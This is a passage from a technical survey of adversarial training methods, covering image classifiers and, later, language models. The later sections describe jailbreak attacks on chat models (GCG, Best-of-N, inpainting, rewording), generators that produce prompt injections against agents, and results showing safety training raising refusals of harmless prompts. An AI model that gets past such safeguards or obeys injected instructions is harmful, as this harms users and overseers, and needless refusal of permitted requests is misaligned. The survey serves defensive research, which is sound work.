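μ = ‖g_c‖ · ‖g_a‖ · (1 − cosine of the angle between them)

For a small perturbation δ, g_a is approximately g_c + Hδ, where the matrix H describes how the clean gradient changes with the input. Expanding the squared lengths gives

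μ = ½ ( ‖g_a − g_c‖² − (‖g_a‖ − ‖g_c‖)² ) ≤ ½ ‖Hδ‖² ≤ ½ λ_max ‖δ‖²

where λ_max is the largest eigenvalue of HᵀH. The limit on μ is therefore proportional to ε² for ℓ2 attacks and to d·ε² for ℓ∞ attacks on images with d values. (Xue and colleagues print d²·ε², which is correct but looser than necessary.)

This is only an upper limit, so it doesn't prove that the conflict grows with the radius. In an experiment with logistic regression on handwritten 1s and 2s, where the worst attack can be computed exactly, μ did grow almost quadratically as ε rose from 0.05 to 0.3, and both accuracies fell. But μ also includes harmless differences between gradients. Two perpendicular gradients can have a large μ, yet a small gradient descent step using their average lowers both losses.

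### Turning the update towards the clean gradient

Conflict-aware adversarial training, Xue and colleagues' method, chooses a new combination for every batch. Let φ be the cosine of the angle between the two gradients and γ a threshold set by the trainer. The update is

u = g_a + k·g_c if φ ≤ γ, and u = g_c if φ > γ

k = (‖g_a‖/‖g_c‖) · ( γ·√(1 − φ²)/√(1 − γ²) − φ )

This k turns the adversarial gradient towards the clean one until the cosine of the angle between u and g_c is exactly γ. In the two-weight example, φ is −0.6. With γ = 0.8, k is 8.33 and u is about (5.33, 4). This update lowers the clean loss, but its dot product with the adversarial gradient is zero, so the adversarial loss doesn't change to first order. If the gradients opposed each other more strongly, the update would raise the adversarial loss, so the rule favours clean accuracy.

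Xue and colleagues argue that their update keeps training from getting stuck when g_a = −g_c, where the equally weighted average of g_a and g_c is zero. But their formula gives k = 1 in that case, so their update is also zero.

A ResNet-18 trained with the conflict-aware method at γ = 0.8 had a clean accuracy of 86.59%, compared with 82.39% for one trained with an equally weighted hybrid loss. Its accuracy under PGD was 74.42%, compared with 47.03%, but this gain is almost certainly an artefact of the attack. Under AutoAttack, the conflict-aware network's accuracy was only 35.17%. Under PGD at a radius of 32/255, its accuracy was still 70.33%, while Shaeiri and colleagues' network, which was trained for that radius, had 16%.

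Xue and colleagues also used Square Attack, which doesn't use gradients, to rule out misleading gradients. The conflict-aware network scored 73.44% and the hybrid network scored 68.08%. But a conventionally trained network scored 70.3% in the same test, so the attack was too weak to show much.

Ordinary PGD training gives ResNet-18 between 42% and 47% accuracy under AutoAttack in the two studies compared at the start. Conflict-aware training therefore seems to have increased clean accuracy but reduced robustness. Raising its threshold γ to 0.9 likewise increased clean accuracy to 90.09% and reduced AutoAttack accuracy to 24.72%.

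### Subtracting the clean gradient

ExGrad often does the reverse and gives the clean gradient a negative weight. It combines three gradients. One comes from clean images and one from attacked images. The third comes from adversarial weight perturbation (AWP), an existing method that computes the gradient on attacked images after nudging the network's weights in a direction that raises the loss. For each batch, ExGrad does the following:

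1. Compute the three gradients.
2. From the current weights, take a small trial step against each gradient in turn, and record how the margin of every attacked image changes. (The margin is the score of the correct class minus the highest other score.) Undo each step.
3. Use these changes to predict the margins for any combination of the gradients, and find the combination that maximizes the average of log σ(margin/s). Here σ is the logistic function and s is the spread of the image's scores, so images with low margins count most.
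4. Update the weights with that combination.

The three coefficients may be negative, but they must add up to 1, and the square root of the sum of their squares can't exceed a limit R. The search in step 3 is a concave problem with three unknowns, so any local maximum is also a global maximum.

On CIFAR-10 with R = 0.8, the clean coefficient was negative in 58.4% of batches in the first epoch and soon in nearly all of them. The measured margins tend to make the coefficient negative, but its size mostly reflects the limit set by R, which the trainer chooses. At R = 1, no coefficient can go below −1/3, and the clean coefficient averaged −0.326 at the checkpoints that Ye and colleagues selected.

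Training can still lower the clean loss when the clean gradient has a negative coefficient. For example, if the clean gradient is (1, 0) and the adversarial gradient is (2, 1), then 1.2 times the adversarial gradient minus 0.2 times the clean gradient is (2.2, 1.2), and descending along it still lowers the clean loss. Over the last 50 epochs, ExGrad's updates would have raised the clean loss in none of the batches at R = 0.8, about 1% at R = 1 and 22% at R = 1.2.

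The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. Attacks on ImageNet-100, a 100-class subset of ImageNet, used a radius of 4/255.

| Dataset and WideResNet | PGD training | AWP | ExGrad, R = 0.8 | ExGrad, R = 1.2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, 28-4 | 83.00% / 49.12% | 82.62% / 51.07% | 83.75% / 51.25% | 79.77% / 49.96% |
| CIFAR-10, 34-10 | 85.74% / 51.84% | 86.13% / 53.51% | 85.30% / 53.98% | 83.27% / 51.00% |
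| CIFAR-100, 28-4 | 53.69% / 24.42% | 53.96% / 25.78% | 57.80% / 27.53% | 50.70% / 26.77% |
| ImageNet-100, 28-4 | 75.86% / 44.81% | 73.02% / 43.21% | 73.53% / 45.36% | 69.07% / 44.57% |

On CIFAR-100, ExGrad with R = 0.8 clearly beat both older methods on clean accuracy and robustness, which is good evidence that it improves the trade-off between them on that dataset. On CIFAR-10, ExGrad gave the smaller network 1.13 points more clean accuracy than AWP did, with almost the same robustness, but it gave the larger network less clean accuracy and more robustness. On ImageNet-100, ExGrad was more robust than PGD training but less accurate on clean images. Ye and colleagues chose every method's checkpoint by its PGD accuracy on the test set, so all of these figures may be slightly too high. An epoch of ExGrad took 1.45 times as long as an epoch of AWP.

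Larger values of R helped against PGD but not against AutoAttack. With the smaller network on CIFAR-10, R = 1.2 gave the highest PGD accuracy, 59.23%, but lower AutoAttack accuracy than AWP. ExGrad measures margins on images attacked with PGD, so it can improve those margins without making the network equally resistant to other attacks.

It may seem odd that adding the clean gradient and subtracting it can both bring gains. With two gradients,

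1.2·g_a − 0.2·g_c = g_a + 0.2·(g_a − g_c)

The difference g_a − g_c is the attack's contribution to the gradient. Subtracting g_c emphasizes this contribution and should favour robustness, while hybrid training dilutes it and should favour clean accuracy. Ye and colleagues' experiments show this pattern. When they fixed the clean coefficient at 0.1, 0, −0.1 and −0.2 in turn, PGD accuracy rose from 55.53% to 57.40% and clean accuracy fell from 84.91% to 81.17%.

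The sign of the clean coefficient therefore mainly determines where a method falls on the trade-off between clean and robust accuracy. The conflict-aware network became more accurate on clean images, but its apparent gain in robustness disappeared under AutoAttack. ExGrad improved on both measures, though probably more because of its other components than because of the coefficient's sign. Removing the AWP gradient lowered its PGD accuracy at R = 1 from 58.95% to 53.37%, while replacing the coefficients chosen for each batch with fixed averages lowered accuracy by only 0.6 points.

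### Separate normalization in training only

Waseda and colleagues found a different gradient conflict. They started with hybrid training and added a penalty on the distance between a network's internal features for a clean image and for its attacked version. The gradient of this penalty opposed the gradient of the classification loss in more than 40% of the network's parameters.

The penalty can shrink in two ways. The attacked image's features can move towards the clean ones, which is the purpose, or the clean image's features can move towards the attacked ones, which may make them less useful for classification. To prevent the second, Waseda and colleagues apply a stop-gradient, which treats the clean features as constants when computing the update. They also give clean and attacked images separate batch normalization layers during training. With z and z′ as the clean and attacked features,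 the loss is

a · L(f(x′), y) + b · L(f_aux(x), y) + c · distance( h(z′), stop(z) )

Here f_aux is the same network with the auxiliary normalization layers, which only clean images use, and h is a small network that predicts the clean features from the attacked ones. The weight a equals the clean training accuracy in the previous epoch, and b is 1 − a, so training emphasizes attacked images more as clean accuracy improves.

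At test time, the network drops the auxiliary layers and classifies every image with the layers trained on adversarial images. This removes the practical obstacle with separate normalization layers, which was having to guess whether each image was clean.

The next table shows the two main changes in a simplified version of the method on ResNet-18. The last column is the cosine similarity between the gradients of the penalty and the classification loss.

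| Change | Clean | AutoAttack | Gradient similarity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 82.93% | 46.50% | 0.06 |
| Stop-gradient | 82.47% | 45.21% | 0.68 |
| Separate normalization | 84.35% | 47.96% | 0.14 |
| Both | 85.51% | 49.30% | 0.59 |

The stop-gradient alone removed most of the gradient conflict but lowered both clean and adversarial accuracy. Separate normalization left the gradients nearly perpendicular and raised both accuracies. Reducing gradient conflict is evidently not enough to improve a network. Waseda and colleagues suggest that the stop-gradient weakens the pull between clean and adversarial features, which makes shared normalization fit both less well, so the stop-gradient helps only when the normalization layers are separate.

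On ResNet-18, the full method reached 87.82% clean accuracy and 49.02% under AutoAttack. In the same study, TRADES reached 81.25% and 48.54%, and LBGAT, which trains a robust network to imitate a conventional network's predictions on clean images, reached 85.00% and 48.85%. The method therefore gained clean accuracy at about equal robustness. On WideResNet-34-10, its clean accuracy was 2.70 points higher than LBGAT's, but its accuracy under AutoAttack was 1.79 points lower, so it could simply have traded robustness for clean accuracy. Waseda and colleagues checked this by training with a perturbation limit of 9/255 instead of 8/255, and report that their method then beat LBGAT on both measures.

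Averaging the network's weights over the course of training raised the WideResNet's AutoAttack accuracy from 50.77% to 54.03% but lowered its clean accuracy from 90.89% to 90.06%. The competing methods were tested without this averaging, so the results with averaging are not directly comparable to theirs.

The discarded layers still affect the result through the filters they share with the remaining layers. If the network uses the discarded layers at test time, ResNet-18's clean accuracy rises from 87.93% to 92.84%, but its accuracy under 20-step PGD falls from 52.13% to 1.98%. The discarded and remaining layers differ in both their statistics and their learned scales and offsets, so these changes in accuracy fit either the two-domain or the two-task hypothesis.

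### Updating only a few parameters

Another way to protect clean accuracy is to start from a conventionally trained network and leave most of it alone. Wang, Ding and Wang (2026), in *Sparse Fine-Tuning for Parameter-Efficient Adversarial Training*, first run one epoch of adversarial training and add up the size of each parameter's gradient. They then select the 5% with the largest totals and update only those:

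θ ← θ − η · m ⊙ (gradient of the adversarial loss)

Here η is the learning rate, m is 1 for selected parameters and 0 for the rest, and ⊙ is element-wise multiplication. In transformers, the search covers only the attention and feed-forward matrices, so the selected parameters make up 3.6% of ViT-B, a standard vision transformer.

They chose this rule because gradient sizes are very uneven across parameters. In ViT-B on CIFAR-10, the top 5% of parameters accounted for 67.7% of the total gradient size. Setting those parameters to zero in a robust network cut its accuracy under 20-step PGD from 43.60% to 3.70%, while zeroing a random 5% cut it only to 39.48%. Wang and colleagues call the selected parameters "robustness-critical", but zeroing them also cut clean accuracy from 85.04% to 29.82%. Since robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, much of the drop in robust accuracy would have happened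 anyway. The test shows that the network depends heavily on these parameters, but it is weaker evidence that they store robustness in particular.

The main comparison is with LoRA, a common fine-tuning method that freezes the network and trains small added matrices. On ViT-B, sparse fine-tuning had 3.04 points higher accuracy than LoRA on clean images and 2.83 points higher under 20-step PGD, with 3.1 million trainable parameters instead of 4.7 million. On Swin-B, another transformer, its accuracy was 3.35 points higher under AutoAttack and similar on clean images. Sparse fine-tuning therefore gave a better trade-off between clean and adversarial accuracy than LoRA and used about the same amount of memory.

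Sparse fine-tuning made ViT-B more robust than updating every parameter did under all four attacks tested, including AutoAttack, and was nearly as robust on the other two transformers. It saves memory because the optimizer stores state for only the selected parameters, but it saves little computation because training still calculates the full gradient. All of these networks were pretrained on ImageNet, so their accuracies aren't comparable with those of networks trained on CIFAR-10 alone.

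### Stopping the attack early

The remaining methods change the attacked images. Friendly adversarial training, from *Attacks Which Do Not Kill Training Make Adversarial Learning Stronger* (2020), stops PGD as soon as the network misclassifies the image. For example, if a linear classifier gives an image a margin of 0.3 and an attack can lower the margin by 1, a full attack takes the margin to −0.7, well inside the wrong class, while the friendly attack stops just below zero.

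Running every step of a PGD attack can push images of different classes past each other, which makes the classes hard to separate. Stopping the attack early reduces this mixing. As the network becomes more robust, PGD needs more steps to fool it, so the attack strengthens during training without a schedule. Stopping the attack early also saves gradient computations, and it works with TRADES too.

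The paper reports higher clean accuracy than conventional adversarial training, with "competitive" robust accuracy. This could reflect a better trade-off between the two, but weaker training attacks also generally give higher clean accuracy. The fair comparison is therefore with PGD training at a smaller radius, tuned to give the same robustness.

### Sparing the important pixels

Redgrave and Czajka (2025), in *Salient Information Preserving Adversarial Training Improves Clean and Robust Accuracy*, keep the attack away from the parts of an image that matter most for recognizing it. They run PGD as usual and then erase its changes in those parts:

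δ′ = δ · (1 − M)

M is 1 for important pixel values and 0 elsewhere. For CIFAR images, M comes from an adversarially trained network and marks the smallest set of pixel values that accounts for half of the total gradient size. For photographs of birds, M can also come from outlines drawn by people.

The reasoning is that adversarial training teaches a network to ignore weak features, including some that belong to the object itself. If the attack can't change the object, the network can keep using those features of the object.

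The linear example suggests a drawback of leaving important pixels unchanged during training. Suppose a feature averages 3/255 in one class and −3/255 in the other. Training against full attacks at 8/255 stops the network from relying on this feature. If the training attacks leave the feature unchanged, the network will rely on it, which helps on clean images and under attacks of 2/255 but hurts under attacks of 4/255 or more, because a real attacker can change the important pixels.

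Redgrave and Czajka tested their networks with AutoAttack at 1/255, 2/255, 4/255 and 8/255. They report higher clean accuracy and equal or better robustness, with the largest gains against the weakest attacks, as expected from the example. They argue that weak attacks deserve more attention because people in their study almost never noticed the smallest changes. But they trained all the adversarial methods at 8/255. Ordinary adversarial training at 2/255 or 4/255 would also favour clean images and weak attacks, so the results don't show whether sparing important pixels helps more than using a smaller radius.

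An earlier method, pixel-reweighted adversarial training, does almost the opposite and weakens the attack outside the important regions.

### Weaker attacks near the decision boundary

Robust Alignment keeps full attacks for most images and weakens them for a few. Wang, Ye and colleagues define a boundary image as one that the network classifies correctly but that an attack of ε/10 can change. When they varied the training attack on these images between ε/10 and zero, robust accuracy hardly moved, although clean accuracy did. Weakening the attack on the other correctly classified images made the network much less robust. Full attacks on boundary images therefore seem to cost clean accuracy and bring little in return. (Wasserstein training and the method for long-tailed data also vary the perturbation between images, but by slope and by class size.)

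The method's second part is a consistency loss. For each image, the method creates two random variants, for example by cropping or flipping, and attacks both. The loss trains the network to make its prediction on a blend of the two attacked variants match the same blend of its predictions on the clean variants. This encourages predictions to change gradually between images. A theorem shows that the loss penalizes curvature in the network's output, but the proof takes the limit as ε goes to zero, so it provides little evidence about attacks at 8/255.

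The table gives clean accuracy followed by AutoAttack accuracy, averaged over three runs. Cons-AT is an earlier method that trains a model to make matching predictions on two attacked variants of an image.

| Dataset and network | PGD training | Cons-AT | Robust Alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, ResNet-18 | 82.92% / 46.74% | 83.42% / 47.72% | 83.69% / 47.94% |
| CIFAR-10, WideResNet-28-10 | 87.49% / 50.96% | 86.90% / 50.83% | 87.54% / 51.76% |
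| CIFAR-100, ResNet-18 | 56.56% / 25.02% | 58.53% / 25.39% | 58.53% / 25.65% |
| CIFAR-100, WideResNet-28-10 | 59.95% / 27.27% | 60.84% / 27.74% | 59.89% / 27.81% |

Robust Alignment was more robust than PGD training in all four cases, with higher or nearly equal clean accuracy. This is a small but real improvement in the trade-off between robustness and clean accuracy. Its lead over Cons-AT on ResNet-18 is about as large as the variation between runs, so much of the improvement may come from the consistency loss rather than from the treatment of boundary images.

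Wang and colleagues also added their method to ReBAT, a stronger existing method that already averages weights. On CIFAR-10, with a variant of ResNet-18, clean accuracy rose from 82.09% to 82.76% and AutoAttack accuracy from 50.72% to 51.65%. RAAT++, a version with a different loss, had the highest AutoAttack accuracy on the CIFAR-10 WideResNet (52.10%), but its clean accuracy was 82.80%, almost five points below that of PGD training.

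## The same shift in language models

Language models read text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words. An attacker can make a pixel slightly brighter, but the smallest possible edit to text adds, removes or replaces a whole token. PGD therefore can't attack text directly. Researchers instead perturb the vectors that represent tokens inside the model, or they swap words in the text. The two approaches produce different adversarial distributions.

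### Distances between words

A language model first turns each token into a continuous vector called an embedding. PGD can perturb embeddings as it does pixels, and the Wasserstein bound of ε still holds if we measure distances between embeddings. But most perturbed embeddings don't correspond to any actual text. An attacker who can only edit text has to move from one token's embedding to another's, and *SemRoDe* (Formento, Feng and colleagues, 2024) points out that these moves often exceed ε. A model can therefore resist every perturbation within ε and still fail when someone replaces a word.

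The radius doesn't measure change in meaning either. Formento and colleagues ran a long embedding attack on a news item about the golfer Tiger Woods, who had "lost out on the majors", and got nonsense when they mapped the perturbed vectors back to tokens. TextFooler, an attack that swaps important words for near-synonyms, kept the sentence grammatical but replaced "majors" with "commandant". Formento and colleagues count this as a good substitution, although it fits the wrong sense of "major".

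Rules can exclude some bad substitutions. *Certified Robustness to Adversarial Word Substitutions* (2019) allows only listed alternatives for each word and, at test time, rejects any that make the text much less probable under a language model. It cites earlier work where people judged that similar substitutions preserved the label, but Gao and colleagues cite later studies that found many grammatical errors and changes of meaning. Copying the clean label to an attacked text is therefore riskier than copying it to an image with small pixel changes.

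Word substitutions also shift the features inside a model. Formento and colleagues found a large Wasserstein distance between the features of clean and attacked text in BERT, a language model that researchers often fine-tune as a classifier. Their method penalizes this distance during training. On a set of movie reviews, it raised BERT's accuracy under the TextFooler attack from 13.8% to 39.0%, while clean accuracy fell from 86.0% to 85.8%. Training on examples from three other word-level attacks gave 38.2% to 40.0% accuracy under TextFooler, so the benefit carried over between attacks. However, the penalty ignores classes, so it could match attacked positive reviews with clean negative ones.

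### Reweighting examples instead of moving them

Gao and colleagues use no attacked text. Their method, distribution shift risk minimization (DSRM), starts from their lemma that P_adv lies within Wasserstein distance ε of P. It aims to minimize the worst expected loss over all distributions within that distance. This worst-case loss is an upper bound on the adversarial loss.

To make the problem manageable, Gao and colleagues consider only distributions over the existing training examples. If example i has weight p_i and loss L_i, the expected loss is the sum of the products p_i·L_i. With n examples and equal weights to begin with, their approximate worst case is

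p = (1/n, …, 1/n) + ε · g/‖g‖

where g is the gradient of the expected loss with respect to the weights. For this sum, g is simply the list of losses, so harder examples gain more weight. (The new weights add up to more than 1, so they need rescaling to form a probability distribution.)

The training algorithm estimates g with a separate validation set:

1. Give every example in the batch the same weight, and take a trial training step on a copy of the model.
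2. Measure the copy's loss on validation examples, and compute how that loss would change with each training example's weight.
3. Change the weights in the direction that raises the validation loss.
4. Train the real model on the batch with the new weights.

This differs from the formula. With an ordinary gradient step, an example gains weight if training on it would raise the validation loss. Training on the examples with the highest losses does not necessarily do that.

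Reweighting also can't reach most of the Wasserstein ball. Suppose a training set has two sentences, each with a loss of 0.1, and each has a variant within ε with a loss of 3. The expected loss stays at 0.1 however we weight the two sentences, but an attacker can raise it to 3 by substituting the variants. The attacker's distribution is in the ball, but reweighting can't produce it because it uses only the original sentences. The reweighted loss can therefore be lower than the adversarial loss, so DSRM loses the guarantee that motivated it. The Wasserstein method that Liu, Wang and colleagues used against robust overfitting doesn't have this gap, because it moves the images before reweighting them.

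DSRM nevertheless did well in tests with BERT. The table gives clean accuracy followed by accuracy under the TextFooler attack. SST-2 and IMDB contain movie reviews, QNLI pairs questions with sentences that may answer them, and AG News contains news items. FreeLB++ is a stronger form of embedding-based adversarial training.

| Dataset | Conventional | PGD training | FreeLB++ | DSRM |
|---|---|---|---|---|
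| SST-2 | 93.1% / 5.7% | 92.8% / 8.3% | 92.9% / 14.3% | 91.5% / 32.8% |
| QNLI | 90.6% / 5.8% | 90.6% / 14.3% | 91.1% / 16.4% | 90.1% / 27.6% |
| IMDB | 92.1% / 10.3% | 93.2% / 26.0% | 93.2% / 45.3% | 93.4% / 56.3% |
| AG News | 93.9% / 28.6% | 94.5% / 36.8% | 94.9% / 51.5% | 93.5% / 62.9% |

PGD training on embeddings barely reduced clean accuracy here, and raised it on two datasets. But it gave little protection on SST-2, as expected if word substitutions fall outside its radius. DSRM was much more robust and took 607 seconds per epoch on SST-2, compared with 1,142 for PGD training. DSRM improved both clean accuracy and robustness at small values of ε, but at larger values clean accuracy fell while robustness kept rising.

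The comparison with PGD training makes DSRM's advantage look larger than it is. Flooding-X, which limits how far the training loss can fall and uses no adversarial examples, reached 28.4% accuracy under TextFooler on SST-2. Gao and colleagues found that conventional fine-tuning overfitted after one epoch, while DSRM kept the test loss lower, so much of DSRM's benefit may come from reducing overfitting. When Formento and colleagues tested DSRM on their movie reviews, BERT's accuracy under TextFooler was 20.0%, only 6.2 points above the undefended model's.

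### Embedding attacks on chat models

Adversarial training for a chat model usually aims to prevent harmful responses, whatever the prompt, rather than to preserve a label under attack. Developers train these models to refuse harmful requests, and a jailbreak is a prompt that gets around the refusal.

Searching for jailbreaks token by token at every training step takes a lot of compute. In *Efficient Adversarial Training in LLMs with Continuous Attacks*, Xhonneux and Günnemann (2024) perturb the prompt's embeddings instead, which takes orders of magnitude less. Their method, continuous adversarial training, uses one loss for harmful prompts under attack and another to preserve the model's usefulness on ordinary prompts. They found that the resulting robustness can extend to attacks made of real text. *MixAT* (2025) combines embedding perturbations with attacks on the text itself.

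*Understanding and Improving Continuous Adversarial Training for LLMs via In-context Learning Theory* (Fu and Wang, 2026) offers an explanation for this transfer. Fu and Wang study a simplified transformer with linear attention that predicts a number from examples in its prompt. They prove an upper bound on its error when an attacker changes the input examples, and part of that bound shrinks as the training radius in embedding space grows.

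A larger radius isn't always better, even though the bound shrinks. In Fu and Wang's formula, the trained model's prediction approaches zero as the radius grows if the embedding matrix stays fixed. Attacks can't change the output of a model that always predicts zero, but such a model is useless, like the zero-weight classifiers that minimize adversarial loss at large radii.

Fu and Wang's experiments with real chat models used a single radius, 0.05, so they don't test the effect of its size, but they do show a loss of usefulness. In the table, attack success is for GCG, a gradient-guided search for text to append to a prompt. The win rate is how often a judge model rated a model's answers above those of an older reference model. Each cell gives results for the original model, then continuous adversarial training, then their version, which also evens out the singular values of the embedding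 matrix.

| Model | Attack success | Win rate |
|---|---|---|
| Vicuna-7B | 84.6% → 12.6% → 16.4% | 76.9% → 36.7% → 65.1% |
| Mistral-7B | 74.6% → 7.4% → 7.6% | 91.0% → 15.8% → 29.1% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 11.2% → 3.4% → 2.4% | 86.0% → 45.7% → 29.7% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 71.2% → 20.6% → 16.8% | 91.1% → 77.1% → 74.1% |

Continuous adversarial training lowered the win rate of all six models tested. The extra penalty reversed much of the drop for Vicuna but lowered Llama-3.1's win rate further.

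### The gap between training prompts and other prompts

A model can resist perturbations around its training prompts and still fail on prompts far from all of them. *Closing the Distribution Gap in Adversarial Training for LLMs* (Hu, Dornbusch and colleagues, 2026) cites models that refused a request but complied after someone translated it or put it in the past tense. The paper's "distribution gap" is between a finite set of training prompts and the much wider range of prompts that can draw out a harmful response. This gap comes mainly from the training set's limited coverage, whereas the shift from P to P_adv comes from attacking each input.

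Their method, Distributional Adversarial Training (DAT), tries to widen the coverage and then attacks the new prompts:

1. Take a harmful response from an existing safety dataset, and have a diffusion language model generate 1,000 prompts that could lead to it. Such a model can fill in any missing part of a text, including the prompt.
2. Keep the 16 prompts that work best against the model being trained.
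3. Perturb their embeddings to make the harmful response more likely.
4. Update the model to make that response less likely and a refusal more likely, while keeping its answers to ordinary prompts close to those of the original model.

The perturbation radius is 10 million, which is effectively no limit, so the number of attack steps determines the attack's strength. This makes the bound of ε on the Wasserstein distance useless.

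Hu and colleagues' theory uses total variation instead. If the loss always lies between −M and M, the robust risk on the real prompts differs from the risk on the generated ones by at most 2Mτ, where τ is the average total variation distance between real and generated prompts for the same response. Two losses in this range can't differ by more than 2M anyway, so the bound helps only if τ is well below 1, and nobody has shown that it is for natural language. Keeping only the most effective prompts also changes the distribution, and the theorem doesn't account for that.

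Hu and colleagues tested the models on 100 harmful behaviors from a separate benchmark, and the table gives the attack success rates. Best-of-N tries many randomly altered copies of a prompt, and inpainting uses prompts from a diffusion model. "Any attack" counts a behavior if at least one of five attacks succeeded. The last column gives compliance on XSTest, a set of harmless prompts that resemble dangerous ones.

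| Model and training | GCG | Best-of-N | Inpainting | Any attack | Harmless prompts answered |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama3-8B, original | 39% | 99% | 98% | 100% | 66.0% |
| Continuous adversarial training | 4% | 0% | 88% | 88% | 46.4% |
| MixAT | 4% | 2% | 77% | 77% | 45.6% |
| Generated prompts, no perturbation | 20% | 88% | 23% | 88% | 53.6% |
| DAT | 8% | 0% | 32% | 36% | 46.4% |
| Qwen2.5-14B, original | 92% | 98% | 99% | 100% | 74.8% |
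| Continuous adversarial training | 9% | 11% | 92% | 93% | 54.4% |
| MixAT | 5% | 0% | 75% | 75% | 38.8% |
| DAT | 5% | 2% | 14% | 18% | 46.4% |

The Llama results support treating coverage and perturbation as separate problems. Generated prompts alone protected the model against inpainting but not against Best-of-N, perturbations alone did the reverse, and only the combination protected against both.

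However, nearly all of DAT's advantage comes from the inpainting attack, which uses the same kind of generator that produced the training data. Against the other attacks, DAT was about as robust as the older methods. The five attacks also don't include translation or past-tense rewording, the failures that motivated the work.

DAT substantially reduced compliance with harmless prompts, by 19.6 points for Llama, the same drop as with continuous adversarial training alone, and by 28.4 points for Qwen. The drop mostly reflects more refusals rather than lost ability, since scores on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice test of general knowledge, barely changed. Llama's score went from 63.8% to 63.9% and Qwen's from 78.9% to 77.3%.

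Increasing the number of effective generated prompts per behavior from one to 16 reduced the success of inpainting against Llama from 54% to 22%, while compliance stayed around 40%. But 16 prompts chosen for being ineffective gave less protection than one effective prompt.

### When more attack data repeat the same attack

He, Wang and colleagues (2026) found in *PIPETTE* that AI agents retrained on a larger collection of attacks ended up easier to hijack. Zorz (2026) reported the finding that November in *Your AI red team may be finding the same prompt injection*. A prompt injection is an instruction hidden in material that an agent reads while working, such as an email or a web page. Developers can generate injections automatically, keep those that succeed and train the agent to ignore them.

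He and colleagues compared two attack generators on 560 practice tasks. Against Qwen3-4B, RL-Hammer succeeded on 33% and produced 4,282 working injections, while PISmith succeeded on 69% and produced 7,132. They then trained agents on each set of injections and tested them with three new attacks on 40 other tasks. The table shows the most effective attack's success rate, followed by the share of clean tasks the agent completed.

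| Agent and training method | RL-Hammer data | PISmith data |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, reinforcement learning | 27.5% / 54.6% | 47.5% / 60.8% |
| Qwen3-4B, supervised | 15.0% / 49.5% | 12.5% / 53.6% |
| Llama-8B, reinforcement learning | 25.0% / 29.9% | 27.5% / 25.8% |
| Llama-8B, supervised | 15.0% / 15.5% | 20.0% / 16.5% |

PISmith's data gave the weaker defense in three of the four comparisons, but only one difference was large, at eight tasks out of 40. The others were one or two tasks. For Llama-8B, the two collections were also nearly the same size, at 1,671 and 1,783 injections. The comparisons are between agents trained on different data, so they don't show that adversarial training made an agent easier to hijack than it was before. Zorz reports that He and colleagues chose the 40 tasks because simple attacks had already succeeded on them against the untrained Qwen3-4B.

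He and colleagues attribute the result partly to repetition. Once a generator finds a method that works, it tends to reuse that method in new words. Both generators include measures to encourage variety, but these respond to wording rather than to the method of attack. RL-Hammer's developers reported that it could satisfy them by changing capitalization or adding irrelevant text. Two injections can thus be far apart in embedding space even though the agent learns the same thing from both.

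To measure variety, He and colleagues sorted the injections by strategy and had a language model rate, from 0 to 1, how well the strategies found so far explained a set of unseen attacks. RL-Hammer's score levelled off early, at about 0.20 for Qwen3-4B, and PISmith's stagnated or fell. A generator rewarded for new strategies reached about 0.60. These scores are good evidence that both original collections were repetitive, but they don't explain why PISmith's was worse for Qwen3-4B. A difference in the agents' caution may explain part of that, since the agent that fell for more injections also completed more clean tasks.

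PIPETTE, He and colleagues' system, combines the more varied attacks with a different training method. After training, attackers who could revise their injections about 250 times succeeded on at most 10% of the 40 tasks, and Qwen3-4B completed 64.95% of clean tasks, up from 61.86%.

### Shifts between tasks

Language models can also learn a task from a few examples in the prompt, without any change to their weights. In this setting, called in-context learning, the tasks themselves can shift. In *Bigger Is Safer*, Zhang, Zhang and Liu (2026) ask how far the distribution of tasks can shift before such a model fails.

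In their setting, each task is a linear regression with its own vector of d weights, and the prompt contains N solved examples. An attacker may choose any distribution of tasks within a W_2 distance ρ of the expected one. Their bound is

worst risk ≤ expected risk + C₁ρ√(d/m) + C₂ρ²/√N + a term of order 1/N

where m is the dimension of each attention head, their measure of capacity, and C₁ and C₂ don't depend on ρ, m or N. If the term with m dominates, the tolerable shift grows like √m, so a model with four times the capacity can withstand twice the shift. The next term doesn't shrink with m, however, so for a fixed number of examples the bound can't support this growth indefinitely.

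The result depends on the strong assumptions that the model has one layer of linear attention, that the tasks and inputs are Gaussian, and that training has reached the optimum, where the model's predictions match those of ridge regression (least squares with a penalty on large weights). The benefit of capacity is also largely assumed, because ridge regression gives the same predictions whatever the value of m, and the factor √(d/m) comes from an assumption about how the model's sensitivity scales. Zhang and colleagues checked their derivations with the proof assistant Lean, which confirms that the results follow from the stated axioms but not that the assumptions describe real language models.

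Zhang and colleagues also tested 21 language models with up to 7 billion parameters by reversing the labels of some examples in the prompt. They measured the largest share of labels that could be reversed while accuracy stayed above 70%. For one family of models given eight examples, this share was 0.44, 0.51, 0.59 and 0.47 at 0.5, 1.5, 3 and 7 billion parameters, so the largest model did worse than two smaller ones. A share above one half is hard to interpret as robustness, because a model that learned the task from its examples would then learn the reversed labels. High accuracy therefore suggests that the model was relying on what it already knew. Zhang and colleagues treat the experiment as qualitative, since reversing labels isn't the same as moving the task distribution by a given Wasserstein distance.
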